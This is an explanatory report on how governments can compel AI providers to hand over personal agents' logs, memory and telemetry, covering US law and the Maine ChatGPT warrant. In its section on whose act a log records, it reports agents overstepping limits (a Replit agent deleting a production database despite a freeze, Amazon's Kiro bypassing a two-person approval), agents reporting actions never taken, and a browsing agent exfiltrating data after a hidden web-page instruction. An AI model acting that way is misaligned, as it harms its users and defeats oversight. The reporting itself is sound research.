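# Government compelled access to the logs, memory and telemetry of personal AI agents

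## What a personal AI agent records and who holds it

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through connected accounts, a browser or a device. It reads the person's email, fills in web forms, books and pays for things, and keeps notes for later use. This work produces agent records: conversations, a log of each step, screenshots of web pages, facts about the user, and technical data such as times and IP addresses. The company that runs the agent, its provider, holds some or all of these records.

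Governments have long had legal powers to make phone companies, banks and email services hand over customer records, and investigators now use those powers on AI companies. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, by the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, describes warrants that US federal agents obtained for user records at OpenAI and xAI. Both warrants concerned prompts that people had typed to an AI model, but an agent leaves behind much more than prompts.

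### Three agents on sale in late 2026

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026), describes its dots as "always-on agents", meaning that they keep working between conversations. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of that post, each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and users can reach it through ChatGPT, text message, Slack or Teams. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (*Newsroom America*, 2026) relays what happened when Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried one. Newton's dot turned down a radio request that clashed with the calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer, and found a lease and checked budget files to help fill in an insurance broker's form. Dots were first offered to higher-paying subscribers, and *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026)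 reported their arrival on the $20-a-month plan on December 2.

Meta's free agent, Muse, runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is kept separate from the user's phone and from Meta's regular cloud systems. A second program, Sentinel, checks each of Muse's internet requests before it goes out, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious.

The third product is ChatGPT agent, a mode in which ChatGPT operates a web browser by looking at the page, much as a person would. It is relevant mainly because OpenAI publishes unusually specific rules on what it keeps from these sessions.

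### One rebooked flight

Dana, in Ohio, and Maria, in Lyon, are invented old friends who write to each other most weeks. Each pays for the same US provider's agent and has linked it to her mail, calendar, bank and browser. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* lists the European Economic Area among the places where subscribers can have such an agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* index of help pages lists a direct connection to financial accounts only in the US, so Maria's agent has to sign in to her bank's website instead, if the agent supports that site. The example assumes that the provider keeps records the way OpenAI describes for its own products.

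Dana is due to fly to France to stay with Maria, but the airline cancels her flight. She asks her agent to find another that gets her to Lyon before the weekend. Her message, called the prompt, is the first record of the task. If she sends it by text message or Slack, the phone company or Slack also handles a copy.

The model then generates text to work out what to do before it answers or acts. This text is called the reasoning trace. It might contain a guess that the old ticket is refundable, or a reminder to check which days suit Maria.

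Next the agent searches Dana's mailbox. It finds the airline's notice and a letter from Maria saying she cannot meet the train on Thursday because she has a clinic appointment. It also opens Dana's calendar and a copy of the ticket. All of this goes under retrieved mail and files, though some of it is Maria's.

The agent opens the airline's site in a browser that runs on the provider's computers. The site requires a login, and Dana approves the use of one she has saved. The browser now holds a cookie, a small file that the site uses to recognize someone who has already signed in. Saved logins and cookies together are the stored credentials.

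The agent then goes page by page, and the action log records that it opened the airline's site, searched for flights on Friday, chose one and filled in the passenger form. An agent that works by looking at the page also takes screenshots. A screenshot captures whatever is on the page, so it may include Dana's date of birth or her last six trips even though the agent didn't need them for the task.

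The agent stops before paying. OpenAI designs dots to ask before a payment or a booking, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide to OpenAI's help pages. Meta's agent, Muse, also needs approval for more sensitive actions but carries on with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Dana agrees to the fare, and her bank and the airline now have their own records of the purchase. Muse would add another party, the payments company Stripe, because Muse pays through Stripe's Link service, which issues a single-use card number for each purchase, as SiliconANGLE explains.

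Finally, the agent tells Dana what it has booked and drafts a note to Maria with the new arrival time. Both texts are model output. The agent may also save memory entries, for example that Dana avoids overnight layovers and that Maria has clinic appointments on Thursdays. Throughout, the provider collects telemetry, which is technical data on when Dana was active, from which IP address and device, and which tools the agent called.

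Then Maria's agent reads Dana's note in Maria's mailbox and adds the train to her calendar. The same provider now holds records of one changed flight in two accounts.

### Where the records sit and how long they last

According to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the data a government can obtain from a personal AI agent depends on whether the company collects and keeps it, and whether the company stores it in a way that links it to a particular user. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes the discussion in which he made this point, held at the Global Network Initiative, a membership body of companies, academics and civil society groups.

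OpenAI keeps chats with ChatGPT agent, the browsing history from those sessions and the screenshots until the user deletes them. Deleting a chat also deletes its screenshots, but OpenAI may take up to 90 days to clear both from its systems. If Dana deletes the flight conversation on March 1, a copy may exist until the end of May, so the government may still be able to obtain it in April. All of these records are tied to her account. Individuals need a paid plan to have a dot, so payment records also link the account to a person.

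The deletion rule mentions the chat and its screenshots but not telemetry, and it is unclear whether a reasoning trace counts as part of the chat. Dana may therefore not be able to delete everything the task produced with one click.

Memory is more complicated than chat logs because it is a second record derived from them. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for up to 30 more days. The memory controls also do less than their labels suggest. According to OpenAI, choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT makes the model refer to a fact less often but does not delete its source. Choosing "Delete and turn off memory" removes the remembered information shown in the summary but leaves past chats in place. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*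 adds that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not include everything ChatGPT remembers.

Users have even less control over what dots remember. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as stating that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and switching off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing without erasing what the dot already has. So Dana can't view or delete the line about Maria's clinic in her dot's memory, and Maria, who never agreed to any of this, has even less control over it.

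Mail is the record whose location people are most likely to get wrong. They know that Google or Microsoft holds it, but connecting it to an agent can create another copy. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes OpenAI's help page on Google apps, which states that when a user connects Gmail, Calendar or Drive, ChatGPT "may create an indexed copy and sync the content". An investigator who wants Dana's mail could then ask two companies for it. If Maria, in Lyon, deletes her letter to Dana from her own sent folder, it remains in Dana's mailbox at one company and perhaps in an index at the other.

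OpenAI and Meta both keep some login credentials from the model. When a user approves a login from 1Password, a password manager, OpenAI does not show the password to the model, and ChatGPT does not store a password that the user types into its special sign-in form. Those protections do not cover a password that the user pastes into the chat, which becomes part of the conversation. A normal login also leaves a cookie, which keeps the dot signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser data. Until then, the provider's computer can access the airline account, or Maria's bank account. Meta keeps Muse's credentials inside the virtual machine and does not show them to the model.

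Users can read at least some of the action log. OpenAI gives dots an Activity view, where selecting a task shows each step the dot took, and Meta keeps what Techlicious describes as a full audit trail. Users who lend an agent their accounts need these records to check what happened in them, but the records would be equally useful to an investigator.

Some agents come from smaller companies that rent a model from OpenAI or another large developer, so each company holds some of the records. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of these business customers' use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or certain other needs require it. The logs may contain prompts and replies, along with data OpenAI derives from them, such as the output of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories like "possible fraud". Because OpenAI's customer is the smaller company, OpenAI's log may show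 that company's account and not Dana's name, and a government might need to ask both companies before it could match a prompt to a person.

Four other holders come into it:

- The user's own device. On a Mac, the ChatGPT app can store some data locally, such as chat titles, while the chats themselves stay in the account, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. Police who seize Dana's laptop might learn that a conversation about a flight to Lyon took place and then have to go to the provider for the rest.
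- The connected services. The airline, the bank and the mail company each log what the agent did on their side. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide for company security teams, treats the logs of services such as Slack and Google Drive as a necessary part of the evidence trail. None of these disappears when Dana deletes a chat.
- The provider's contractors. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and on those of service providers, in the US and around the world, and may send portions of it to contractors for labeling and safety work.
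- The employer, if Dana uses an agent through her job. Agents of this kind run inside a workspace that the employer's administrators manage, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* sets out. The administrators decide how long data stays, with a minimum of 90 days, according to the listing for OpenAI's agents in Slack's app directory. Deleted conversations leave OpenAI's systems within 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep them.

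The rules for business customers also make an exception for records the law requires a company to keep. A court can override a company's published retention period.

Records can also outlast the product that made them. OpenAI began retiring group chats in ChatGPT in July 2026, but existing group history remains available. It has retired its Atlas browser as well, and still has a help page about the browser data users saved.

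Under its separate privacy policy for Europe, which covers Maria, OpenAI also receives information from security and safety partners to prevent fraud and abuse. Her file may therefore contain information that neither she nor her agent provided. OpenAI stores content in the US and elsewhere, so her records may not be in Lyon, where she lives.

### The words for a government demand

Legal process means any formal demand that the recipient must answer. The main kinds differ in who must approve the demand before it goes out.

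A prosecutor, grand jury or government agency can issue a subpoena, which is a demand for records, usually without a judge's prior approval. A recipient who thinks it goes too far can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. A court order, in the narrow sense used in US surveillance law, comes from a judge under a standard set by the particular statute, which is often easier to meet than the standard for a warrant. To get a warrant, the investigator must show a judge probable cause, roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in the place or account in question, and the warrant must describe what investigators may search. Intelligence agencies have their own instruments, such as directives to companies, and European states use other names, so it is more useful to know what the issuer had to prove, and to whom, than what the document is called.

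US law also separates the content of a communication from non-content, which is data about the communication, such as the sender, the time and the account details. The distinction is easy to draw for a letter, where the words are content and the addresses and time of sending are non-content. Investigators can generally get non-content on a weaker showing.

Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and a model's replies are content. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that traffic between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even with no human at the other end, and they have counted search queries and web form entries as content. The argument is convincing for Dana's request and the agent's answer, but telemetry is fairly clearly not content.

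An agent's other records are harder to classify as content or non-content. Dana's action log might show that the agent called the mail tool at 2:02, searched the mailbox for "Maria Thursday", and entered "Lyon" as the destination. The first entry looks like non-content, but the second and third, in the same file, look a lot like the queries and form entries that courts have treated as content. A memory entry is even harder to classify, because the model wrote it for later use and nobody sent it to anyone, though its substance came from a private letter.

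A gag order is a legal ban on telling the user or the public about a demand. Only the company is then in a position to object, because it can't warn the user, who might otherwise try to fight the demand.

### Five questions to ask of each law

The laws that let governments access agent records were written in different decades and for different purposes, from criminal investigation to foreign intelligence. They can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

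1. Who may demand the records? It could be a detective in Ohio, a federal agency, an intelligence service or a French prosecutor. A power that belongs to one of them may be closed to the others.

2. Who approves the demand, and on what standard? At one end a judge looks at evidence about Dana in particular. At the other an official signs a form, and nobody outside the agency looks at it first.

3. Which agent records does it reach? The answer may be everything from the prompt to the screenshots, or only account details and telemetry. For memory and the action log it may be unclear.

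4. Whose data does it cover, and where? Dana is in the United States and Maria is not, which changes the protection that US law gives each of them. The account holder is also not the only person in the records. An Ohio detective who gets Dana's file gets Maria's letter about the clinic with it, and a French investigator with an interest in Maria may find that half of her correspondence is in an American's account.

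5. Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? Dana may hear of a demand before the company answers it, long afterwards or never. Maria would probably not hear of a demand for Dana's account at all, because any notice would go to the account holder.

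## What agent records reveal that email and search history do not

An Ohio detective can learn a good deal about Dana without her AI agent's records. Her email company has years of her emails and Google has her searches, and police were requesting both kinds of records long before anyone sold a personal agent.

### One week in three places

Dana and the week below are invented. That week, the airline cancels her flight to Lyon, and she is thinking about leaving her job at a small accounting firm to work for herself.

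| Day | Mailbox | Search history | Agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The airline's cancellation notice; Maria's letter about the clinic | "cancelled flight refund rules" | Prompt asking for a flight before the weekend; searches of mail and calendar; screenshots of the airline's site |
| Tuesday | New ticket; note to Maria with the arrival time | "lyon weather" | Memory entry that Maria has clinic appointments on Thursdays |
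| Wednesday | Notice that a bank statement is ready | "freelance bookkeeper rates" | Dana's message that she can't stand her manager and wonders how long her savings would last; three months of bank transactions that the agent read to answer her |
| Thursday | Nothing about work | "how much notice to quit ohio" | A resignation letter that Dana asked for and never sent; a folder called "Freelance plan"; in it, a copy of her employer's client list, which the agent found attached to an old email |
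| Friday | Boarding pass | Nothing | Memory entry that Dana is leaving her job |
| Sunday | Photos from Maria | "evening mass lyon" | Nothing |

An investigator learns from Dana's mailbox that she flew to Lyon, whom she visited and that her friend had a clinic appointment. Her emails don't mention her job. Her search history shows that she was wondering about quitting, but not why. Only the search history shows that she looked for a church service on Sunday. The agent's records contain her reason for wanting to leave, the state of her savings and the words she would use to her manager. They also contain a decision she hasn't made and a client list she may not know she has.

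### Several accounts in one record

Agents can draw on many accounts for one task. Abdalla reports O'Shaughnessy's warning that a tool connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and logins, and that users may not know the extent of that access.

Some of what an agent sees has little to do with the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a day of errands. Eleven of its actions served the day's goals and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. The study included those seven by design, so they are examples of overreach and not a measure of how often it happens. Real products have also collected too much. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants built into web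 browsers, found that assistants collected page content from health portals after the user had logged in. One of them, Merlin, also recorded the contents of forms on a page. Dana's search history would show at most that she had looked for such a portal.

Still, a mailbox already brings many accounts together, because airlines, banks, shops and doctors all send email to it. The agent adds the pages those emails refer to, such as the transactions on a bank statement and not just the notice that the statement is ready. It adds them only for accounts that the user has connected and the agent has opened, and people say they are reluctant to connect them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT. On average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot their search history, email or device, even for a subscription worth $200.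 The survey came a year before OpenAI launched dots, and people may act differently when an agent offers to rebook a flight.

### Reasons, plans and letters never sent

In July 2026 the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski argued in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that a prompt reveals more than a search. A search is a few words, while a prompt is often a paragraph in which someone explains a motive, the order of events and a state of mind. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use chatbots, makes the similar point that search companies have to infer much of what they know about a user, whereas chatbot users state it outright and in detail. Whether this difference changes the constitutional protection depends on how courts read *Chatrie v. United States*.

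Studies of real conversations suggest that people disclose a lot to AI assistants. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, most often about jobs and education, habits, and mental state or mood. People rarely stated their age or gender, but the context of a request could reveal it. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to classify 179,057 conversations donated by the same group, and 21.31% contained personal health information. In 3.62% the privacy risk was high or extreme, for example because the user named a hospital or a stigmatized condition. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of the model's classifications by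 hand and agreed with 94% of them.

In Tran and colleagues' survey of Americans, 47% said they had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances, although 82% considered such conversations sensitive. Respondents also rated these conversations as more sensitive than email. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described sharing fears with ChatGPT that would be hard to share "with a close friend".

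None of this shows that chats reveal more than searches do. The best evidence for that is Zaman and Garimella's comparison of data from 212 of their Indian volunteers, who donated their Google and YouTube histories as well as their chats. A language model guessed each person's traits from one source at a time, and the researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

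| Source | Age | Education | Voting | Gender | Religion | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Google Search | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT was the best source for age, education and voting, and searches were better for gender, religion and income. Most of the gaps are small for a group of 212, and 174 of the 212 were men, which makes gender easy to guess. The test may also understate what chats reveal, since the researchers first removed messages in which people openly described themselves. So there is no good evidence that a chat history is a better guide to who someone is. The test didn't cover motives, so the claim that chats better reveal why someone did something rests on argument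 and example. The argument is strong, because people rarely explain themselves in a search box the way they might tell a chatbot why they can't stand their manager.

The resignation letter is a clearer case. In an email program, it might have stayed as a draft, but if Dana had deleted it, she would have had some reason to think it was gone. With an agent, the conversation includes her request, both rewrites and the finished letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, points out that people use chatbots to test ideas they might never admit to anyone. An investigator reading the conversation would see things Dana considered and decided against.

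### What the system has concluded about the user

Memory is the part of the record with the least precedent in email or search. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about volunteers, mostly in the US and Europe, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a wish, a belief or a fear. Of these psychological entries, 73% concerned desires and 16% intentions. GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels matched the researchers' own 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% figure is less certain.

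Users can't easily find out what the system has kept. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people, gave each 83 personal facts that an assistant was unlikely to guess, and had them chat with five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. In ordinary conversation ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 facts and Claude 26. When the researchers asked specific questions, the assistants revealed, on average, another 21% of the planted facts that their memory pages didn't show. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the facts on a memory page, but both could repeat some of them.

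Deletion did not fully work either. After the researchers deleted all memory and chats, ChatGPT still revealed planted facts in 26.7% of direct tests, while Gemini revealed none in the same test and a few under trickier questioning. The sample was small, with only two invented users. But a company can't repeat an unusual fact unless it still has it somewhere, so Dana's memory page is a poor guide to what her provider could be forced to hand over. It is less clear whether the provider could find that fact in its systems and produce it.

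With an agent, a company's files already contain inferences about the user, written out and dated. An investigator could draw similar inferences from Dana's mail using a model like Zaman and Garimella's, which identified a user's country with an F1 of 0.86 and gender with 0.76 from chats that contained no open self-description.

An agent's memory also changes what people tell it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, based on US census records, over 80 sessions with a support agent. One version of the agent consulted its notes from earlier sessions, and the other kept notes but did not use them. By the later sessions, analysis of the notes revealed more about the users whose agent had consulted them, and the gap generally widened. The agent would mention something from an earlier session, and the user would confirm it and add a detail, which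 went into the notes. A pilot with eight people suggested the same effect, even though they had been asked not to state personal attributes. An agent that Dana has used for a year may therefore hold more about her than the same number of separate conversations would.

### Other people's data and working logins

Police who obtain a mailbox have always obtained the other half of the correspondence, so they could read Maria's letter in Dana's mailbox even if Dana had no agent. Dana's agent records a fact about Maria from the letter in Dana's file, and that record survives separately from the letter. The agent can also send facts about Dana to Maria. When Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails, it put 59 of the 83 planted facts into messages to an outside recipient at least once, including health details that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. They tested only Gemini in this way.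 If Dana's agent did the same in its note about the train, details of Dana's health would be in Maria's mailbox in Lyon, where a French investigator interested in Maria could read them.

Agent records are more likely to contain sensitive information because users tend to share whatever seems useful. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students disclosed sensitive information when they thought the chatbot needed it for a good answer. Some kept it in because they feared that hiding it would make the answer slightly less accurate.

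The clearest difference is that an agent's files may include logins for other accounts. A mailbox can also help someone get into other accounts, since most websites send password resets by email, but investigators normally get a copy of the mail and not control of the address. In the first forensic study of a personal agent, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers. They found access tokens and keys for AI services and for messaging accounts such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A token opens the account as it is today, including messages that arrive after the police have copied the agent's files. Having a token does not give the police permission to use it, and a warrant for the agent's records does not by its terms cover the user's bank account.

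### Asking the record a question

An investigator searching thousands of emails has to know what to look for, but an agent's memory is built to be queried in ordinary language, so in principle someone with access could ask whether the user has money troubles and get an answer. Jarin and colleagues found that the wording of the request mattered a great deal. Some health facts that never came out under direct questions did when the researchers asked for help with a related task.

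This advantage is shrinking because an investigator can also load a mailbox into a language model and ask it questions. In both cases, the model writes the answer for the investigator, so the answer is not a record from the time of the events. It may help police find the right email or prompt, but the email or prompt is the evidence.

### What investigators could already get

EFF, one of the strongest advocates of protecting chat logs, calls them "deeply personal, just like your emails" and bases its argument for requiring a warrant on that similarity. Few agent accounts yet cover as long a period or as much variety as a mailbox. Dana's mailbox goes back years and includes messages that other people wrote to her without a machine prompting them.

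A seized phone reveals even more, since it holds messages, photos, location data and often email. *AI and My Values* (2026) asked 20 people whether they would know a stranger well after reading all the private conversations on that person's device, and eight said yes. One of them thought they would know the stranger better than most acquaintances do, though without body language or tone of voice.

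Police can also obtain a phone's contents without the agent provider's help, whereas the provider can hand over only what it has kept and can link to Dana. If she had deleted the week's conversations and the 90 days had passed, an investigator might find less in her agent account than in her search history.

The records can also help the person they describe. Suppose Dana's employer tells the police that she stole its client list. Without the agent's records, the police would have a copy of the list in her files and a motive. The conversation shows that she asked for "a plan for going freelance" and never mentioned clients, and the telemetry might show that she wasn't active when the copy was made. In a real case from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company founder's production database, although the founder had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that it had deleted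 the data "without permission", according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The server's log alone would have shown a deletion from the founder's own account.

### Mistakes in memory

Most memory entries are accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each one with everything the user had written. It judged 77% to be direct statements or fair paraphrases and 14% to be reasonable inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. Some entries scored too low because they drew on an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others overstated what the user had said. For example, when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

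That error is harmless, but errors of the same type can matter in an investigation. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing complaints as lasting conditions. For example, a question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent cough. They studied 7,051 entries from before February 2026, and OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT's memory works. Dana's records contain the same kind of error. Maria wrote that she had a clinic appointment on one Thursday, and the agent saved that she has appointments on Thursdays. Someone who read only the memory entry would think Maria was under regular treatment.

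Mistakes can also persist. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users often left a wrong assumption uncorrected, and it went back into the notes and shaped the next guess. Refusing to answer did not help. When the researchers told simulated users not to state their attributes, a user who declined to talk about health insurance became more likely to appear uninsured in the next round of guesses, whether or not that was true.

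Investigators who use a model to profile a suspect would add errors, and those errors would affect some groups more than others. Zaman and Garimella's model misidentified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the US or Britain, and did not correctly identify anyone over 45.

### Whose act the log records

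An agent's action log can be accurate and still mislead about what its user chose to do. Suppose Dana asks her agent for a freelance plan, and it goes through her old mail and copies what looks useful, including a client list, into a folder called "Freelance plan". The log correctly shows that the list was copied on Thursday evening, but the agent, not Dana, selected it. If Dana had emailed the list as an attachment, the message would be fairly good evidence that she chose to send it, because an ordinary email program doesn't pick attachments.

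Gruber and Hilgert describe the central problem for investigators as "what the agent actually did versus what the user requested, knew, or intended". They installed OpenClaw on a test machine, carried out one action at a time and compared the disk before and after. The richest files were the session transcripts, which hold the conversation, the reasoning traces and each use of a tool. With a complete transcript, an investigator can separate the user's words from the model's. Running the same request again would not settle a dispute, because the model may choose different steps and leave different records.

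Plenty of evidence shows that agents do things their users didn't ask for. Wang and colleagues collected 695 documented failures of deployed AI systems from two public databases. In one, Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, used an engineer's access rights to bypass a two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists taking on extra work without permission among the ways delegation fails. An outsider can also make an agent do something its owner doesn't want. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that starts sending data out after it reads a hidden instruction on a web page.

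The agent may even have chosen the search terms. For *SPILLage* (2026), Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues ran web agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, with shopping requests that also contained private facts the task didn't need. The agents disclosed these facts in what they typed and, about five times as often, in what they clicked. In the paper's example, a user with diabetes wants glucose test strips and the agent types a search for strips "for recently divorced women". Before 2025, an investigator who found that search in Dana's history could reasonably have assumed that she typed it.

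These studies show that not every line of an action log reflects something the user wanted, but they don't show how likely it is that the agent, rather than the user, initiated any given act. The databases record failures and leave out the far larger number of tasks that went well, and the shopping tests used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with prompts that the researchers had filled with private details.

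What Dana typed is the best evidence of her intent, although people also type things to let off steam or try out an idea. Her message about her manager shows that she was unhappy, but not that she planned to take anything. An approval is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who have to check an automated system's recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny, so a click on "approve" for a list of files doesn't prove that Dana read the list.

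A step that the agent took by itself, such as copying the client list, shows what happened but little about what the user wanted. What she did once she could have known about it is better evidence. The case against her becomes much stronger if the agent's summary mentioned the list and she then opened it and wrote to the clients on it. The best evidence would then be the letters in her mailbox. The summary needs checking, since *Babysitting AI Agents* also lists agents that report actions they never took. The mail company's logs could confirm whether the attachment was opened.

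The memory entry that Dana is leaving her job should carry the least weight as evidence. She never said she was leaving, and the model inferred it from a letter she didn't send. But the entry is short, clear and easy to quote, and it could remain in her agent's memory even after she deleted the conversation that shows what she asked for.

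## The Stored Communications Act and the Maine warrant for ChatGPT records

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, is the main U.S. law on how police can get Dana's agent records from the company. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a warrant from a court in Maine for a ChatGPT user's records. It is the first publicly known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, though earlier ones may be under seal.

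### Finding a user through a question about Sherlock Holmes

Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had been looking since 2019 for a person who helped run at least 15 forums on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The forums had at least 300,000 users and carried images of child sexual abuse, according to *Precedent*, an article on the German technology news site heise. Investigators knew the suspect only by a username.

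While chatting with an undercover agent on one of the forums, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared two exchanges unrelated to the crime. In one, the suspect had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The other involved a 200,000-word poem, and ChatGPT's answer included a sample in the style of Donald Trump about loving the song "Y.M.C.A.", according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

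*Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that the warrant identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, dated to about April 18, 2025, and by ChatGPT's replies. For the whole of that month, OpenAI had to hand over the person's names, login details, IP addresses and session records, and anything else that showed who the person was. Thomas Brewster, the Forbes reporter who broke the story, wrote that the warrant also covered the user's other conversations and payment data. Gizmodo reported that the government had not asked for identifying information, but the briefing contradicts this.

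OpenAI replied with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The investigators did not depend on it, because the suspect had revealed enough in the forum chats, mentioning seven years living in Germany, a father who served in Afghanistan, and being too overweight for a military job. Military recruiters told the agents about an applicant who matched this description. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Base with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) names the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. The case is good evidence that a court will approve such a warrant and that OpenAI can answer it. Because the investigators did not depend on the records, it is weak evidence that they help solve crimes.

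The warrant was also unusually narrow. It covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. Five pages of the affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the warrant application, were about those replies, according to slides for a Stanford course, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). A second account was therefore very unlikely to match. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had searched for a street address could identify party guests and a pizza driver along with an arsonist. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a more common one. Investigators call a demand for such a list a reverse search. Whether the Constitution allows reverse searches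 is a separate question, which the Supreme Court took up for location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (Ohm, 2026) argues that the law needs limits on reverse searches.

The FBI's January 2026 warrant to xAI was more conventional because agents already had a suspect, a man accused of stalking a couple, including by making false emergency calls that sent police to their home. Agents searched his house, and he admitted in an interview that he used AI. His Chromebook's browser history showed searches for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The FBI then went to xAI and received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The FBI also alleges that he used Grok to write a complaint about the husband and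 sent it to the husband's employer.

### What the 1986 Act allows

In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional protection for their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have given that information to a company. This rule is called the third-party doctrine. By 1986 people were starting to leave messages and files on other companies' computers, and a Senate committee feared that these "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection". Congress responded with the Stored Communications Act. Section 2702 bars providers from disclosing what users write, with a list of exceptions. Section 2703 sets out what a government agency needs to force disclosure.

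The Act applies to two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, as an email or phone company does. A remote computing service offers storage or computer processing to the public over a network. When the Act passed in 1986, a typical customer of such a service was a business that sent its accounts to someone else's mainframe. The same company can be both kinds of provider, and legal scholars have complained for years that the distinction no longer matches how online services work.

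Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, divide the data into three groups: content, six types of basic subscriber information, and all other records. Each group corresponds to a step in section 2703:

| Legal process | What the investigator needs | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge; the records must be relevant to an investigation | Name, address, session times, length and type of service, phone number or other identifier (including temporary IP addresses), and means of payment |
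| Court order under § 2703(d) | Specific facts that give a judge reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | The same, plus other non-content records |
| Warrant | Probable cause, shown to a judge | Everything, including content |

The text of the Act protects content less than the table suggests. It requires a warrant in every case only for content that a communication service has had in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less, which means temporary storage on the way to the recipient or storage as a backup. For older messages, and for content in a remote computing service, the text lets investigators use a subpoena or a § 2703(d) order if they notify the user. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, note that on some readings a message also loses warrant protection once the user has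 opened it. They want Congress to require a warrant for all content instead.

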